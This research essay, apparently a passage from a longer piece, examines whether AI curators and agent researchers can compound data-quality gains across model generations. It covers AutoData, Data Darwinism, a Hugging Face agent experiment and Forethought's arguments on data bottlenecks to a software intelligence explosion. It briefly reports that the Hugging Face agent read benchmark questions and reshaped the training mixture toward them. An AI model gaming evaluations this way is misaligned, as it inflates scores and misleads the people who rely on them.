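A filter working on a fixed crawl can do no better than the best possible selection of pages. Suppose that selection would give a multiplier of 4, and the first curator achieves 2. If each later curator closes half of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale, the multiplier rises to 2.8, then 3.4, and so on towards 4, which corresponds to a k of 0.5. In practice k would probably fall over time, because curators would remove spam and broken pages first, and each later improvement would require harder judgments about fewer pages.

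Plain rewriting has a similar problem. Its benefit leveled off once the rewriter reached somewhere between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and it adds no facts that human text doesn't already contain. Both limits suggest a low k_curator.

Better data may also help larger models less. The extreme case is the projection that unfiltered text would overtake text from one rule-based filter at about 10³⁰ operations. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites filtering as an improvement whose benefit may shrink as compute grows. This argument is weaker if compute stays fixed and only software improves, because the successor then doesn't get the larger training run that would make it better at learning from bad text.

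New methods could run out as well. Developers can fix text extraction or remove duplicates only once, so a researcher that rediscovers these repairs on a clean corpus gains nothing. Patel and Han's 12.0x includes several such repairs.

### What a stronger curator might add

The benefit of using a larger rewriter levels off mostly when the task is restating simple pages. Capability may matter more when a model fills in missing reasoning, checks facts or writes new material, as the results on word problems and Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining suggest.

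A model can also write better text by thinking for longer, and its successor can then learn to produce such text without the extra thinking. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes this as one way to exceed the quality of existing human data, and adds that it is easier to construct a hard problem and verify its answer than to solve it. The method is most convincing for mathematics and code. Running a program gives a result that may not appear in the corpus, so the successor can learn something new. A curator has no comparable check for a claim about medieval trade, and thinking longer may only make its mistake more persuasive. So k could be much higher in some subjects than in others.

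Yang (2026), a thesis by one of the developers of Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, lists finite human data as one limit on language models. Another is that people can use only the training algorithms they discover and explore. Better data curation helps with the first limit, but overcoming the second requires a researcher who is better at finding training algorithms.

### Agents as data researchers

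Research on data may be unusually easy to automate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that many past improvements in pretraining corpora look like the kind that automated researchers could test with ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a recipe and keep the rest the same. A researcher can train one model on each version of a corpus and see which model does better, without knowing why. If Greenblatt is right, data progress could speed up a lot once models do the research, even if the gains from each method they find are limited.

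In 2026 several teams tried this with agents, language models that write code, run it and use the results to decide what to do next. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro choose 2.6 percent of the pages in ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus built with CLIMB's clustering method. The agents wrote selection programs that could use each page's length, variety of wording, topic, format and predictability. To test each program, the system trained four 125-million-parameter models on the selected pages for about ten minutes each. The agents wrote 1,200 programs, so the search took about 800 H100 hours.

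One of the two winning recipes selects a third of its pages at random to keep the selection varied. For the rest, it draws three pages at a time and usually keeps the one with the best combined score. Predictable text raises a page's score much only if its wording is also varied, which keeps out repeated boilerplate.

At sizes up to 897 million parameters, the better of the two recipes reduced loss by only 0.05 to 0.2 percent compared with random selection. Judging by how loss falls with model size in the same experiment, at most about 4 percent more compute would produce the same reduction. At 1.3 billion parameters, random selection did slightly better than either recipe. Benchmark scores rose at four of the five sizes, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

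It was a hard test, though, because ClimbMix is already so clean that DCLM's classifier, a perplexity filter and RegMix all did worse than random selection on loss. The loss was also measured on text from ClimbMix, which favours a random sample of ClimbMix. Switching from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix had probably already captured much of the available gain, since it cut the time nanochat takes to match GPT-2 by 27 percent.

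The experiment also tested whether a more capable judge helps. For part of the corpus, Google's Gemini 3 Flash counted each page's false claims, reasoning steps and invalid steps. The best recipe using these counts had a loss of 0.9502 bits per byte, compared with 0.9504 for one that used only length and variety of wording. Random selection gave 0.9518, with a standard deviation of 0.0008, so the difference between the two recipes is far too small to show that checking facts helped.

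*Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) started with messier text and had models develop instructions for cleaning it. One model looked for problems in sample pages, a second wrote cleaning instructions, a third applied them, and a fourth graded the results from 1 to 10. The best instructions became the starting point for the next round. The system ran 30 rounds for each of eight categories of academic web pages, and the resulting instructions cut 672 billion tokens to 504 billion.

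A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 44.1 on 18 benchmarks with the cleaned text and 40.2 with the raw text. Text cleaned with lower-graded instructions from the same search gave 41.2, so the choice of instructions mattered. Almost nine-tenths of the gain over raw text came from four multiple-choice tests on which the raw-text model did little better than guessing, including MMLU, where the score rose from 27.5 to 46.1. The other 14 benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points on average, and HellaSwag fell by 3.1. Cleaning may have helped the model learn how to answer multiple-choice questions, in which case its knowledge improved less than the scores suggest. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same scores, apparently from the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

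The system also discovered only ordinary cleaning steps in every category, such as deleting menus and duplicate sentences while keeping equations or drug names. Mi and colleagues didn't compare its instructions with any written by people, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents beat a competent engineer, only that they can do this work for many categories without one.

### Can agents trust small experiments?

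Greenblatt's argument depends on getting correct results from tests that use little compute. Mi and colleagues found that differences between cleaning strategies often appeared only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and that the strategies' rankings could reverse during training. By the compute rule and at the rate used earlier, each of their full runs would take about 6,000 H100 hours, roughly 9,000 times as much as one of AutoData's tests. A thousand such runs would cost about $12 million at two dollars an hour. A leading developer could afford that, but the runs would only test models with 3 billion parameters.

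Agents have done better with models that handle both pictures and text. A team at Hugging Face gave Claude Opus 5 a budget of 11,000 H100 hours to find a better training mixture for a model with 2 billion parameters. In 19 completed runs, it raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8 to 62.8 percent. Five researchers had worked for months and used more than 200,000 H100 hours to produce the baseline, but it was simply all of their datasets shuffled together. The agent could read the benchmark questions. After finding that most questions in one test were about recognising names, places and text, it cut general questions about pictures from 22 to 12 percent of the mixture. Some of the gain may therefore come from targeting those ten tests.

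The agent barely used its tool for writing new training examples. It calculated that a day's output would fill less than 1 percent of a training list, and stuck to filtering, repeating and reordering existing data. The Hugging Face team considered this short-sighted because a few million new examples might have helped.

Other agents have also favored small adjustments. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), agents matched, within ten attempts, strong published methods for selecting image-text data, but they mostly tuned variants of what they already had. When the system required them to cite and adapt an earlier method on each attempt, one agent built a recipe that beat the published ones with a tenth of the data. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes a single agent that used only one of six kinds of data operation until the developers gave its work more structure.

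Agents also struggle to build on their own results. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to improve a fixed model on six benchmarks by preparing its post-training data. The agents beat their first valid attempt in 14 of 24 cases. But of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended with a worse one. The decline does little harm if the agent keeps its best version, but it suggests that more attempts alone won't produce steady progress.

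Writing new data is harder still. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write training tasks that a particular model would solve between one and four times in six attempts. With 45 minutes per task, no agent scored above 20 out of 100, and at least three-quarters of their tasks were too easy or too hard. Quadrupling the time raised the strongest agent's score substantially but left the cost of each usable task almost unchanged. These are post-training tasks with automatic checks, so the result may not apply to pretraining text.

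There is better evidence that research ability grows with general capability. The Hugging Face team describes a test by the company Prime Intellect in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model by improving its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting program and the human record, Opus 5 closed just over half, and Sonnet 5 closed 27 percent. The test covered only optimisers, but it suggests that k_researcher is above zero. How much k_researcher adds to k also depends on how much of a better researcher's advantage comes from better data.

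### Forethought on data bottlenecks

Even if models take over AI research, a lack of data could slow their progress. Forethought considers this possibility for a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate on roughly fixed hardware. It concludes that data shortages would slow the process but not prevent acceleration.

Forecasts of such an explosion extrapolate from past trends in software efficiency, and much of that progress may have come from better data. According to the argument, the gains from data came mostly from finding and copying good human work. Once models surpass the best human experts, they will have no better examples to copy and must make their own. Better filters won't help, because they can only select from what people have already produced.

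New research methods would cause another shortage. Today's models understand the transformer because millions of tutorials, discussions and programs explain or use it. If a model invents a replacement for the transformer, one written description won't teach the next model nearly as well. Developers would have to generate many varied examples, or find ways for models to learn from fewer. Forethought calls this burden the "paradigm tax".

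On this view, neither shortage would stop acceleration, because each would make later steps harder by about the same proportion as earlier ones. Successive steps that would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months would take 18, 12 and 8 months if each took 50 percent longer. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time. It adds that data in many fields has already been approaching the level of top experts, apparently without a slowdown, which suggests the effect is small.

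The argument works if a shortage makes each improvement take longer but leaves its size unchanged. If a shortage makes the improvements smaller, it lowers k. For example, cutting a k of 1.2 by a third gives 0.8, and the gains level off. A curator working on a fixed crawl faces the second case, since extra time can't improve on the best selection the crawl allows. A researcher is closer to the first case, because more time allows more attempts at a new method. Forethought's conclusion is therefore much more plausible for k_researcher than for k_curator.

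Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, objects that models need data to master AI research in the first place. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports his view that this will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson of Forethought replies in the same article that "The market economy will find a way." Developers already spend heavily on data, and some guesses put data generation at about 20 percent of their compute. This spending shows that they want better data, but it doesn't show that money can always buy it. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, so the disagreement is mainly about what happens afterwards.

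Compute may be the more serious obstacle. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the objection that progress requires compute-heavy experiments, so adding automated researchers would stop helping once there were too few chips to run their experiments. Testing data recipes at a realistic scale requires such experiments, and some methods help only in large training runs. In its essay on data, Forethought concedes that this could "very plausibly block" an explosion, but classes it as a shortage of compute rather than data, a distinction that matters little to a developer trying to improve data.

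Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms suggest that this dependence on scale could either slow or speed up future progress. They cite an estimate that, with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Future progress at fixed compute could be similarly slow. But if an intelligence explosion began with far more compute than today's, it might lead to the discovery of many methods that nobody can currently test.

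### An experiment to estimate k

A developer could estimate k_curator without running many generations. It would train several curators of the same design on the same human text, using 1, 10 and 100 times a baseline amount of compute. Each curator would then prepare the same original pages by the same method, with no help from outside models. The developer would train identical successors on each resulting dataset, at several levels of compute, and calculate the multipliers.

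Suppose the multiplier is 1.5 with the weakest curator and 2.4 with the strongest. The multiplier then grows by a factor of 1.6, or 0.2 orders of magnitude, while the curator's compute grows by two orders of magnitude, so k_curator is about 0.1. The wide range of curators is important because, with a k this small, the second turn of a real loop would add only 4 percent, which could easily be indistinguishable from noise. Existing studies of rewriter size come close to this design, but their rewriters had been trained on far more text than the successors, and the studies mostly reported scores instead of compute multipliers.

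A chain of three or four generations would still be needed as a check, because the first experiment improves curators with compute, while a real loop improves them with data, and the two methods may not produce equally good curators. In the CLIP studies, higher scores on a standard test didn't make a model a better filter.

To estimate k_researcher, the developer would give each model, and human researchers for comparison, the same experiment budget to design a recipe. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes related tests, such as isolating data's role in software gains and assigning compute budgets at random. In either experiment, the successors would need to be much larger than the models used to design the recipes, because AutoData's small gains disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters.
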